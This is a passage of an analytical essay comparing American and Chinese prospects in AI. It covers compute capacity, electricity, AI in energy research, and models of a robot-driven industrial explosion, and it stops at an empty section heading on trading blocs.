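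The American lead in computing power matters more for deploying AI than for research. Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. In this example, research speed grows roughly with the square root of computing power, because adding experiments and researchers brings less than proportional gains. Deployment grows in direct proportion to computing power, so if both countries had equally good models, the United States as a whole could run about nine times as many AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

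### Horinger and Colossus 2

Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest AI data centres. Cottier and Bye estimate that it has about 7 percent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026).

Neither Huawei nor the Chinese government publishes the figure, so Cottier and Bye estimated it from satellite images. They counted and measured the cooling units on each building, then estimated how much heat these could remove and so how much power the equipment inside could use. They left out one zone of the campus because its few cooling towers could not cool powerful AI chips. Blurred fan blades and what looked like water vapour above a tower suggested which buildings were running. To infer which chips were inside, they used Huawei's estimated sales and assumed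 a four-month delay between sale and use.

The three buildings in operation at Horinger hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together, the chips have about as much computing power as 81,000 H100s, with a 90 percent confidence interval from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2 has about 14 times the central estimate. The ratio would be about 31 at the low end of the interval and about 8 at the high end.

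Comparing only two sites could mislead, since China might spread its chips over more places. Cottier and Bye found two other Chinese sites that may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and the national ratio of between five and nine is smaller than 14. But Huawei's sales make it hard to explain the gap by dispersion alone. Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, each with about 76 percent of the performance of an H100. Together, they would provide only about 60 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2.

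Huawei's chips also need more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates the power of the working equipment at 170 megawatts, or about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100's worth of computing. A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts, or about 0.7 kilowatts for the same amount of computing. On these rough figures, China needs three times as much electricity as the United States per unit of computing power but generates only 2.4 times as much. If each country gave the same share of its electricity to AI and had all the chips it wanted, China would still have slightly less computing power.

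This disadvantage may last for some years. Epoch AI projects that by early 2028 Horinger's electrical power will have doubled, while its computing power will have grown by only about three-quarters. Huawei hopes to fit in more transistors by stacking circuits vertically, but its first AI chips to use this method will not arrive until 2030.

The site also gives some idea of how fast China builds. Workers began clearing the land in October 2023, the first building opened 20 months later, and the third was running by August 2026. Building a transmission line in an advanced economy can take longer than the campus has taken so far.

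### How closely the two countries mirror each other

In an October 2026 essay for *Foreign Affairs*, historian Niall Ferguson, Oxford doctoral researcher Lisa Klaassen and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt argue that the United States and China are each strong largely where the other is weak. The United States has the most advanced chips and models but an ageing grid and too few minerals. China has ample electricity and strong manufacturing but lacks the most advanced chips.

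They argue that physical resources mattered little from the 1970s to the 2010s, because a company could copy software at almost no cost. Advanced AI again depends on energy, minerals, chips and enormous amounts of capital, and only a few firms in two countries have enough of all of them. In their view, a country below some minimum in energy, capital and computing power cannot compete at all and has to depend on a supplier that can change the price or stop the service. They compare this to nineteenth-century Britain, whose power came less from its territory than from its control of coaling stations, sea routes, telegraph cables and finance.

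For the same reason, they think the contest may depend more on who can afford it than on who reaches AGI first. They describe a trilemma in which a great power can have any two of technological leadership, worldwide military commitments and generous welfare, but is unlikely to have all three. In 2024 the United States spent about $881 billion on interest, more than the $874 billion it spent on defence. They also cite HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship of 1906, which made Britain's existing battle fleet obsolete and gave Germany a chance to compete from a nearly equal start. A comparable change in chip design could reduce the value of the chips American companies have already bought.

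The economist Andrew Watt accepts much of the comparison but disputes the part about debt. He argues that a government that borrows in its own currency can manage its debts through prudent policy, and is limited instead by real resources, such as workers and materials. Watt thinks electricity matters more than finance, and that China has a fundamental advantage as an "electrostate" while the United States remains a "petrostate".

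The costs of one data centre, Horinger, suggest that electricity prices currently have little effect on the cost of computing power. Epoch AI puts its capital cost at $6.4 billion, or about $1.3 billion a year if the equipment lasts five years. Electricity for its 170 MW, plus a quarter more for cooling and losses, would cost about $150 million a year at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about a tenth of the total. If electricity were free, the same budget would buy only about 12 percent more computing power. If its price doubled, the total cost would rise by about a tenth.

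Cheap electricity is therefore a small advantage in AI, and getting it soon matters more. Money solves more of the American power shortage than of the Chinese chip shortage. An American company with idle chips can pay for expensive turbines or move to a site with spare power, but export controls may stop a Chinese company from buying Nvidia's best chips even at twice the price.

That could change as data centres need more power. Another 100 GW of data centres running all year would use about 880 TWh, a fifth of US annual electricity generation, and no company could supply that much from turbines on its own site. Chinese production of chips and memory is also rising. If China solved its chip problem before the United States solved its grid problem, electricity would start to give China a strong advantage. Based on Epoch AI's projections for Huawei, that is unlikely before 2030.

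### What AI has contributed to energy technology

AI has produced its clearest gains in running existing equipment and narrowing down what to test, but the slow steps in most energy technologies come later.

Fusion reactors heat a gas of light atoms until the atoms join and release energy. The most common design, the tokamak, holds the hot gas in place with magnets. In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (2022), Degrave and colleagues trained an AI controller in a simulator and then used it to control a real tokamak in Lausanne. It adjusted 19 magnetic coils thousands of times a second and held the gas in several shapes, including two separate droplets at once. Two years later, Seo and colleagues used AI at a tokamak in San Diego to predict a common instability up to 300 milliseconds ahead and avoid it.

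Better control removes one obstacle to fusion power, but others remain. The reactor's inner wall must survive years of neutron bombardment, and engineers can fully test a material for this only by bombarding it for a long time. The plant must also produce its own tritium, a rare form of hydrogen that it burns as fuel. ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France, is not scheduled to run on its full fuel mixture until 2039. In December 2022, an experiment in California became the first to release more fusion energy than reached its target. It produced 3.15 megajoules from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

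Battery research offers a better measurement of time saved. *Closed-loop optimization of fast-charging protocols for batteries with machine learning* (Attia et al., 2020) describes a search through 224 candidate methods for charging lithium-ion cells quickly without wearing them out. Each full test took weeks. One program predicted a battery's lifetime from its first cycles, and another chose which candidates to try next. Together they found good methods in 16 days, while an exhaustive search would have taken more than 500. This thirtyfold saving applied to one step, and the result was a better way to charge an existing battery.

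AI has predicted large numbers of new materials, but their usefulness is uncertain. In 2023 Google DeepMind announced a model that had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, about 380,000 of them stable enough to be promising for technologies such as batteries and solar cells. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a sample and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Even a good candidate has to survive decades of heat and damp in a solar panel, or thousands of charges in a battery. Faster prediction of ageing can shorten testing, but buyers and insurers will still want some evidence from the field.

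Nuclear fission needs less discovery, since engineers have known how to build working reactors for seventy years. In 2025 Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory began using AI to draft the engineering and safety reports for licence applications. American regulators took about three and a half years to review NuScale's first small reactor design, so a faster process could save a year or two. Construction takes longer, and the third reactor at the Vogtle plant in Georgia took ten years to build.

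Geothermal companies use AI mainly to find heat underground. In December 2025 the start-up Zanskar announced that it had used its models to find a geothermal system in Nevada with no visible signs at the surface, such as hot springs, and had confirmed it by drilling. Earlier explorers had found such systems mostly by accident. Better maps mean fewer dry wells, which saves money because drilling is the main expense. Zanskar still has to drill production wells, obtain permits and connect to the grid. Fervo, another American company, has cut its drilling times sharply, mostly by borrowing methods from the oil industry.

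AI could help grid operators soonest, because they have the least to build. DeepMind reported in 2019 that forecasting the output of 700 MW of American wind farms 36 hours ahead had raised the value of their electricity by roughly 20 percent, because the owners could promise deliveries in advance. In a 2025 trial in Phoenix, software from Emerald AI delayed less urgent work on a cluster of AI chips, which cut the cluster's power use by a quarter for three hours during peak demand.

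This kind of flexibility could do much to ease the American shortage. Researchers at Duke University estimated in 2025 that the existing American grid could take on about 76 GW of new demand if the new users cut back for 0.25 percent of the time, or about 22 hours a year. The IEA estimated the same year that sensors and AI-based management could free up to 175 GW of transmission capacity worldwide without new lines. Both figures describe potential capacity, which local bottlenecks would reduce.

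Adoption of AI in the energy sector is uneven. PV Tech's *AI data centre demand to 'more than double' by 2030* reports that Chinese state energy companies were "rushing" to add DeepSeek's models to their operations, though using a chatbot is very different from running a grid with AI. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* cites an IEA finding that policies on open electricity data cover only 10 percent of world consumption. Without such data, outside developers have little data for training models.

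### Who would gain from much cheaper energy

Countries that import most of their fuel would gain first, because generating more of their own power would save them money and make them harder to coerce. Japan, South Korea, India and much of Europe spend a lot on foreign oil and gas and are vulnerable when supplies stop, as the Hormuz crisis of 2026 showed. About a fifth of the world's oil used to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Evans (2026) reports for Carbon Brief that the IEA calls the crisis the largest energy shock in history and finds that it is "turbocharging" the switch to electricity.

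Oil and gas exporters would lose income, but at different speeds. Electricity supplies only about a fifth of the energy that consumers use directly, so a cheap new power plant does little at first to replace oil in ships, aircraft and chemical works. Gas exporters are more exposed because power stations burn so much gas. When demand for oil falls, the producers with the highest costs stop first, so Saudi Arabia could keep selling oil long after Canadian oil sands had become unprofitable. But the Saudi government depends on oil for more than half of its revenue, so a low price would hurt it even if it kept its customers. The United States also exports oil and gas, but its economy depends far less on them.

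Manufacturers of energy equipment could gain the most, and many of them are Chinese. The IEA found in 2022 that China's share exceeded 80 percent at every main stage of making solar panels, and in 2025 that China made more than three-quarters of the world's batteries. In nuclear power, Russia nearly matches China. The IEA counted 52 reactors on which construction began between 2017 and 2024, of which 25 used Chinese designs and 23 used Russian designs.

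An American laboratory could therefore make the discovery and China could collect most of the income. Bell Labs in New Jersey demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. Researchers at the University of Texas described the lithium iron phosphate battery in 1997, and Chinese companies now make almost all batteries of this type. These cases support Mitre's argument that adopting a technology well matters more than inventing it. In 2025, solar power contributed the most to growth in world energy supply for the first time, according to the IEA's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources* (2026). Even a small improvement to solar power would therefore spread through an already large Chinese industry.

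A country that dominates the supply of energy equipment has less leverage in a crisis than one that dominates the supply of fuel. If an oil exporter stops deliveries, its customers may run short within weeks. If China stopped exporting solar panels, installed panels would keep working for decades, and only new construction would suffer. The threat would be most serious for a country trying to expand its electricity supply quickly, as a country with an AI lead would want to.

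### From a better design to gigawatts

The recent change in solar cells shows how long a new design can take to reach wide use, even when the last stage is unusually fast. Researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute in Germany presented a design called TOPCon in 2013. It adds an extremely thin layer of oxide that reduces losses where the metal contacts meet the silicon. Manufacturers worked for years on making it cheaply, and it took roughly nine years to reach the market in quantity. Then Chinese factories converted their lines, and its share of China's cell production rose from about 8 percent in 2022 to about 70 percent in 2024.

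If AI had cut the nine years to one, the conversion would still have taken two. It was that quick because the new cells used much of the same equipment and the factories, workers and customers were already there. A design that needed new machines would have taken longer. So an AI-designed cell might plausibly go from idea to dominance in three years if it suited existing factories, most of which are in China.

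Even then, the effect on total supply would be small at first. Suppose the new cell produced 25 percent more electricity per panel, a far bigger improvement than TOPCon, and every factory adopted it at once. The world installed about 600 GW of solar panels in 2024, so the gain on that many panels would equal another 150 GW. At a typical average output of 15 percent of capacity, this would produce about 200 TWh a year, or 0.7 percent of the electricity the world used in 2025, while the IEA expects demand to grow by more than 3.5 percent a year in both 2026 and 2027. Fusion or a new kind of fission reactor would add nothing in the same period, because the first plants would still be under construction.

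Even if the technology arrived overnight, the leading country's gain would be limited. American users pay about $570 billion a year for electricity, at an average price of about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is close to 2 percent of GDP, so making all of it free would save about as much as one year of ordinary economic growth adds. New uses, such as making fuels from air and water or running far more AI, would bring larger benefits, but each would need its own factories or chips.

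Shale oil and gas show that an energy technology can shift power between countries, but that the shift can take decades. The Texas company Mitchell Energy began experimenting with shale in 1981 and found a cheap way to fracture it in the late 1990s. American oil production began rising steeply about ten years later, and in 2020 the United States became a net exporter of petroleum. The added supply let the United States sanction Iranian oil with less fear of shortages at home, and American gas replaced part of Russia's supply to Europe after 2022.

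A new energy source could hurt oil exporters well before it replaced much oil, because even a small surplus can sharply lower prices. World oil prices fell from about $115 a barrel in June 2014 to less than $30 in January 2016 because of a surplus of only around 2 percent of world supply. Exporters that expected a cheap substitute might also pump more oil while they could still sell it, lowering the price before the substitute replaced any. An energy breakthrough could therefore weaken some petrostates within a few years. It is much less likely to help one great power overtake another in that time, unless machines also became much faster at building the mines, factories and power lines it would need.

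## Robotics and manufacturing: machines that build more machines

Mines, factories and power lines take a long time to build partly because people have to build them, and the number of people hardly changes each year. If robots could do this work and also make more robots, the workforce could grow as fast as any other product. Researchers call this an industrial explosion, meaning fast, self-reinforcing growth of physical production without human labour. The main estimates suggest that a fully automated economy could double its output about every year, after a slower start, but they assume robots far more capable than today's. China installs about nine times as many industrial robots a year as the United States, so it might gain more from an industrial explosion even if an American company built AGI first.

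### Why a fixed workforce limits production

A country gains little today by doubling its factories, because it has nobody to staff the extra ones. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) argues that this is why people consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, while most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment.

A toy economy shows what changes when machines no longer need workers. It has 100 machines, each with one operator, and two industries that matter for growth. Each machine in the materials industry supplies 10 tonnes of material a year. Each machine in the machine-building industry builds 2.5 new machines a year, each containing 4 tonnes of material. A quarter of all machines wear out every year.

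The economy needs 10 machines to build replacements for the 25 that wear out, and another 10 to supply the 100 tonnes of material for those replacements. The remaining 80 make consumer goods. There are only 100 operators, so a 101st machine would stand idle and nobody has a reason to build it.

Now suppose the machines run themselves. If 50 supply materials and 50 build machines, they produce 500 tonnes and 125 new machines in a year. After 25 wear out, the economy has 200 machines, and a year later it has 400. The growth rate depends on how much machine time goes into each new machine. Here that is 0.4 machine-years for the materials (4 ÷ 10) and 0.4 for the building (1 ÷ 2.5):

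growth rate = 1 ÷ (machine-years per new machine) − share that wears out = 1 ÷ 0.8 − 0.25 = 1, or 100 percent a year

This growth needs no inventions after the first automation, but its rate is limited even though labour is free. *Even if workers could live on air* (Vienneau, 2014) makes the same point about an economy in which robots make robots, where the amounts of each good needed to make the others set a maximum growth rate.

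Consumption slows growth but does not stop it. If 20 of the toy economy's 100 machines build replacements for worn-out ones, 40 make consumer goods and 40 add capacity, the economy grows by 50 percent a year and doubles in about 21 months.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect physical production to accelerate later and more slowly than AI research. A company can run millions of copies of a new AI model as soon as training ends, but would need years to make millions of robots. Their research note, which they call rough, divides the process into three stages.

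In the first stage, AI directs human workers. It watches them through cameras and microphones, advises each one in real time and reorganises whole factories. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold without better robots. The best manual workers produce up to twice as much as the average, so better instruction might double output. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average, so better management might triple it. People who lose office jobs to AI could also move into manual work, which might double output again. Together, these gains would multiply output by 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10.

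That is probably too high. Twice as many workers would not produce twice as much if they had to share the same machines. Binder also finds much smaller gains from better management in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, part of a technical series behind the essay. American plants at the 90th percentile produce about 50 percent more per unit of input than the average plant, and only about a third of such differences come from things AI could plausibly fix. Fixing them would add about 17 percent to output, not 200 percent. The estimates differ partly because Davidson and Hadshar used even better firms for comparison.

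In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. A network of factories could make all the parts for more robots and more factories, though no single robot would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar use two methods to estimate how long the number of robots would take to double with today's physical technology.

One way to estimate how fast factories could build more factories is to compare what they produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturing added about $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, it would take about two years to produce as much value as those assets are worth. Robots would have to replace human labour, which makes up about half the cost of production, but automated factories could also run day and night. Better management by AI might then shorten the time to a year or less.

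The other estimate is based on how quickly a humanoid robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and was twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. That price assumes the factories already exist. Including the cost of building new ones quickly raises the estimate to between one and two years, and replacing human engineers and managers with cheap AI lowers it to about one year. Davidson and Hadshar are not entirely consistent, because at one point they conclude that the first doublings would take "a few years".

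Later doublings should be faster, since manufacturers usually get better at making a product as they make more of it. Davidson and Hadshar expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. Suppose it takes three, and the first three doublings take a year each. The next three take six months each, and the three after that take three months each. After just over five years there are 512 times as many robots, and by then the number is doubling every six or seven weeks. But the calculation assumes that everything else robots need, such as power stations and mines, gets cheaper at the same pace.

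The third stage, nanotechnology, has the least evidence behind it of the three. In this stage, very small machines assemble objects from tiny parts. Small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar suggest days or weeks as the shortest doubling time for machines. Complex things can clearly copy themselves that fast, but it doesn't follow that anyone could design a machine that does so and also builds power stations.

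### Binder's calculation from American industry

Binder, a physicist by training who works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, replaces the toy economy's two industries with 402. The US government's input-output tables record what each industry bought from every other in 2017, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium. Other tables record each industry's buildings and equipment and how fast they wear out.

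Binder removes the human workers from this economy and adds the robots and computing power that would replace them. The next step is to find the mix of industries that can grow fastest. In that mix, every industry grows at the same rate, and this has to hold for every good:

amount produced = amount used up in making other goods + replacements for worn-out equipment + (growth rate × amount already installed)

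The economy's maximum growth rate is the highest rate at which all 402 of these equations can hold. John von Neumann developed a method for computing it, which QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* explains with working code. At its maximum rate, the United States economy would double about once a year. The fastest-growing mix of output contains far more heavy industry than the present economy, with machinery making up 17 percent of output, compared with about 1 percent now.

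*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* adds the obstacles one at a time, using a slightly reduced set of 398 industries. The table converts the paper's growth rates into doubling times. Each row also includes the obstacles from the rows above it.

| What the model includes | Doubling time at today's working hours | Doubling time with plants running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 months | 10 months |
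| Cost of robots and computing | 15 months | 11 months |
| Twice as much equipment for mining and fuel | 16 months | 12 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 18 months | 14 months |
| People consume roughly half of the surplus | 36 months | 26 months |

The essay's estimate for an economy that reinvests half of its output is 20 months. That is shorter than either figure in the last row, apparently because the estimate leaves out delays and rising material costs.

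Binder's model assumes that a robot body costs only $30,000 and replaces about four workers, because it works around the clock. The essay states that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. In the detailed figures, with plants running day and night, that increase lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 18. This is a noticeable delay, but growth would still be far faster than normal.

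Raw materials are a smaller obstacle than many people expect, because mining is only about 1 percent of output. Copper is among the metals most affected. Mined ore now contains about 0.5 percent copper, and an economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15 percent, which would require roughly three times as much equipment per tonne of copper. Aluminium could replace copper in most electrical uses. Oil is a bigger problem, since building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the remaining reserves. Switching to solar or nuclear power would lengthen the doubling time from 11 months to about 17 or 18. A reader pointed out that the solar estimate includes only four hours of battery storage, and Binder agreed that this is not enough.

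These results assume a closed economy, which matters for the balance of power. The world may have plenty of a metal while a particular country has none and depends on a rival for it.

Construction delays reduce growth more when growth is fast. In the toy economy, if every new machine took an extra year to install, growth would fall from 100 percent a year to about 55 percent. Binder assumes that robots could finish most factories within three to six months, compared with one to two years now. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, so that speed is possible for at least some buildings. With delays averaging two years for structures, the economy would still double in about 17 months.

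Part 3 suggests that the true maximum growth rate may be higher, with doubling times of four to eight months, because companies chose today's methods when labour was expensive. A steel mill from 1947, for example, used many workers and little equipment. If robots made labour cheap, that older method would have an advantage because each unit of equipment would produce more steel. Part 3 is more speculative than the rest of the work, and it assumes that AGI removes all regulatory delays.

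### The slow first years

Real restaurants and offices can't switch to mining overnight, as the machines that make consumer goods can in the toy economy. Suppose that 80 of the 100 machines can make only consumer goods and never wear out, while the other 20 copy themselves and double in number every year. The total rises to 120 after one year, 160 after two and 240 after three. The total first doubles in about 2.6 years, then doubles again in only 1.4, because by then most of the machines can copy themselves.

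*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* finds the same pattern in the American data. Machinery and metal production can double within months because both start small and other industries can supply them. Among the industries that growth depends on, electricity and other utilities are the slowest to grow because they are already large and expensive to expand. If people keep consuming as much as they do now and plants keep their present hours, utilities double in about 4.3 years and double again two years later. The times are almost the same if half of output is invested, plants run day and night, and there is a half-year construction delay.

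If plants ran day and night, the number of robots would pass 20 million by about the fourth year. For comparison, IDC, a market research firm, forecasts in *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) that companies will ship about 510,000 humanoid robots in 2030, though it does not assume an AGI-driven rush to automate.

Regulation could lengthen the early years considerably. Permits and land disputes, for example, already take up much of the time needed to build a transmission line. Binder argues that a ban in one place would only move the factories elsewhere, since the profits would be enormous and a country that refused would fall behind. That is a good reason not to expect a permanent worldwide halt, but it is a weaker argument about timing. A delay of a few years would make little difference to whether an industrial explosion ever happens, but it could determine which country has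 one first.

Binder similarly treats slow adoption as minor, because nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. But if two countries get AGI within a year of each other, the first could lose its lead by spending three years debating whether to adopt robots.

### Can robots do all the work?

The estimates depend on machines being able to do almost everything in the supply chain, including repairs. Binder argues that a few exceptions would not matter much at first. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, so output could grow twentyfold, or just over four doublings, before labour ran short. If people had to do a quarter of the tasks, output could grow only fourfold, or two doublings. Both calculations assume that displaced workers, such as accountants and welders, can learn the remaining tasks.

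The economists Jones and Tonetti model automation as a gradual process in both production and research, based on how it has spread over the past 70 years. On that view, the important question is how long the last tasks take to automate. Binder expects AI to automate them before labour runs short, but offers no evidence about how quickly it will do so.

A reader of Part 1 suggested that advanced chip production might be the hardest thing to copy. Binder answered that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so more spending could make up for long delivery times. But cost is a poor measure of how hard something is to replace. A chip plant needs machines that only one or two companies can make, and tripling the price would not triple the number made next year. Another reader noted that older kinds of chips would be easier to mass-produce.

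Current robots fall far short of the assumption. Binder notes that industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over fifty years, and that people have used remote-controlled machines for skilled work since the 1940s. Binder believes the missing part is intelligent control, which AGI would provide. Present systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is impressive by past standards, but factory work also demands reliability. A robot that gets each step right 99 percent of the time would complete a 100-step job without a mistake only 37 percent of the time. Data on physical tasks are also expensive to collect, so the shortage of practice material that Reed describes for office work may be worse for physical work.

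More than 60 percent of the humanoid robots shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research or the collection of training data, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global humanoid robot shipments soar nearly 300 percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026). Only 13 percent, or roughly 3,000 robots, went to manufacturing. The shares going to the two main manufacturing uses, factories and warehouses, are both rising.

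Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood", according to the person who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum. That seems right, because the analyses show that physical production could grow very fast if AGI could operate every machine that matters, but leave open whether it could. People can also expect fast progress in AI without expecting an industrial explosion. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* predicts an intelligence explosion but rejects forecasts of explosive economic growth.

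### Where the robots are

The world's factories had about 5 million industrial robots in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. That was more than twice as many as seven years earlier, but growth was far slower than a doubling every year. The federation expects annual installations to rise only from about 600,000 in 2025 to 806,000 in 2029.

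| Country | Industrial robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,200 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | Under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | 10,500 | +15% |

China accounted for 59 percent of the world's industrial robot installations. Chinese companies supplied 195,000 of the robots installed in China, about five times as many as the United States installed from all suppliers. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) reports that installations rose 44 percent in China's metal and machinery industry, the sector that would have to grow most in Binder's model.

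China leads in total robots but trails several countries in robots per worker. The Robot Report gives 166 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers in China, compared with 446 in Japan, 449 in Germany and 1,220 in South Korea. The United States is also ahead of China. The total matters more for how much a country can build, but the low number of robots per worker shows that Chinese factories still rely heavily on people.

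Humanoid robots are even more concentrated in China, though counts differ. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists three shipment counts for the first half of 2026: 19,100 worldwide, more than 22,000 worldwide, and a Chinese industry alliance's count of more than 30,000 from Chinese companies alone. Estimates of China's share range from 77.9 percent in TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) to more than 97 percent in its *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026). Some of the difference may come from counting robots by where they were sold instead of who made them.

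Humanoid robot shipments are growing fast on any of these counts. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) reports more than 38,000 shipments in the first nine months of 2026. Ngo's *China dominates global humanoid robot shipments in 2025, outpacing US rivals* (2026) estimates about 13,000 for all of 2025, with American makers such as Tesla and Figure AI far behind their Chinese competitors.

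Chinese robots are also cheap. Unitree, the second-largest maker, sells its child-sized G1 for about $13,500, while Tesla reportedly hopes to get the price of its full-sized Optimus down to $20,000. This comparison overstates Unitree's advantage, because a small robot that performs on stage can't do an adult's factory work. Part 1 puts the current cost of more capable humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

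China also has a strong position in robot parts. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes a "chokehold" over inputs that include magnets, which robots need for their motors, and batteries, which power them. American companies are stronger in the chips and AI models that control robots. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, saw this division at a January 2026 trade show in Las Vegas, where more than half of the humanoid exhibitors were Chinese and Nvidia presented new models for controlling robots.

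The Chinese government is trying to extend its advantage. The Wilson Center's *The Deployment Gap* cites a Reuters finding that the authorities had directed more than $20 billion towards humanoid robots and related technologies. A January 2026 government plan calls for training grounds and early use in factories, which could provide the practice data that robots lack.

### Losing the race to AGI and leading in industry

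Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a conversation between Tom Davidson and William MacAskill, raises the possibility that an authoritarian state could achieve industrial dominance even if it loses the race to AGI. Such a state might find it easier to move workers and materials into heavy industry and to overrule objections. China is the obvious candidate, since it already has the largest industrial base.

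Whether a larger base can make up for a late start depends on the doubling time. If the leader's production doubles every D years and its rival's industry is R times as large at the outset, the leader needs this much time to catch up before the rival automates too:

head start needed = D × log₂(R)

The ratio of Chinese to American industry varies widely between measures, so the table includes several. It assumes that China eventually gets equally good AI and then grows at the same speed.

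| Measure of industry | China relative to the United States | Head start needed if output doubles every year | If it doubles every two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value added in manufacturing | About 1.7 times | 0.8 years | 1.5 years |
| Electricity generated | 2.4 times | 1.3 years | 2.5 years |
| Industrial robots installed per year | 9 times | 3.2 years | 6.3 years |
| Steel produced | About 12 times | 3.6 years | 7.2 years |

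A six-month American lead in AGI would not be enough on any of these measures. Slow growth in the first years would increase the lead needed. China would also begin with more of the heavy industry that fast growth requires, so its slow period might be shorter. Binder could not find reliable Chinese data but expects a somewhat higher maximum growth rate there, because Chinese production uses more labour and less equipment.

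The first stage of Davidson and Hadshar's sequence, in which AI directs human workers, could help China too. This use of AI is most valuable to a country with many workers, and China has roughly ten times as many people in manufacturing as the United States.

The counterargument is that industry would no longer be separate from AI. A leader with AGI could design better robots and factories, shortening its doubling time while the follower still relied on human labour. The leader could also refuse to share the AI that made automation possible. But it would need parts for its first robots, and China could restrict exports of magnets and batteries at that stage.

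China's shortage of chips may matter more, since every robot needs computing power to control it. Part 1 assumes that a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips can do the thinking of about 130 workers. The Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by March 2026 match about 690,000 H100s, so on that assumption they could do the thinking of 11 million workers, or about a tenth of China's manufacturing workforce. But the estimate of how much computing power it takes to match a human brain could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. The chips could therefore be enough to replace every factory worker in China several times over, or only about 110,000 of them, in which case China could have millions of robots without enough chips to control them.

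## Whether one country could out-produce all the others

If machines can build more machines, a country with a head start might eventually produce more than the rest of the world combined. Tom Davidson examined this possibility in an August 2025 essay for Forethought. A country that far ahead could gain a decisive strategic advantage without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. Davidson calls the essay speculative and tentatively concludes that the United States or China probably could outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying its technology. He considers only the economics, not whether other states would use force to prevent it.

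### Why a larger economy could pull away

Countries that grow at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes, but a larger economy would extend its lead if its size made it grow faster. Self-copying machines alone would not cause this, since the toy economy built on them grew at a fast but steady rate. Growth accelerates if technology also improves with scale. Forethought explains that twice as many factories and AI systems would make twice as many goods, so output would more than double if the extra AI systems also found any improvements.

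Davidson illustrates this with a formula for hyperbolic growth:

Y(t) = Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t)

In this model, a country's growth rate at any moment equals its current output times a constant, k, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. A country that starts with output Y0 produces Y0 ÷ (1 − k × Y0 × t) after t years. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 30 and 20, and k is 1/900. After 25 years, the larger one produces 30 ÷ (1 − 25/30) = 180 and the smaller one produces 20 ÷ (1 − 25/45) = 45.

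| Year | Larger country's output | Its growth rate | Smaller country's output | Its growth rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3.3% | 20 | 2.2% | 1.5 |
| 15 | 60 | 6.7% | 30 | 3.3% | 2 |
| 25 | 180 | 20% | 45 | 5% | 4 |
| 29 | 900 | 100% | 56 | 6.3% | 16 |

Both countries start at ordinary growth rates. The smaller one reaches an output of 30 in year 15, so it always follows the same path 15 years behind, but the gap in their output grows much larger.

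The formula gives infinite output in year 30, so it must fail before then. The gap would still widen on a more realistic path. Davidson calculates that a country with 1.5 times its rival's output is about 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of 3 percent. If growth accelerated and then levelled off at one doubling every two years, a 14-year lead would amount to seven doublings. The leader would then produce 128 times as much as its rival, or more than 99 percent of their combined output.

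### Trading blocs and the halfway mark

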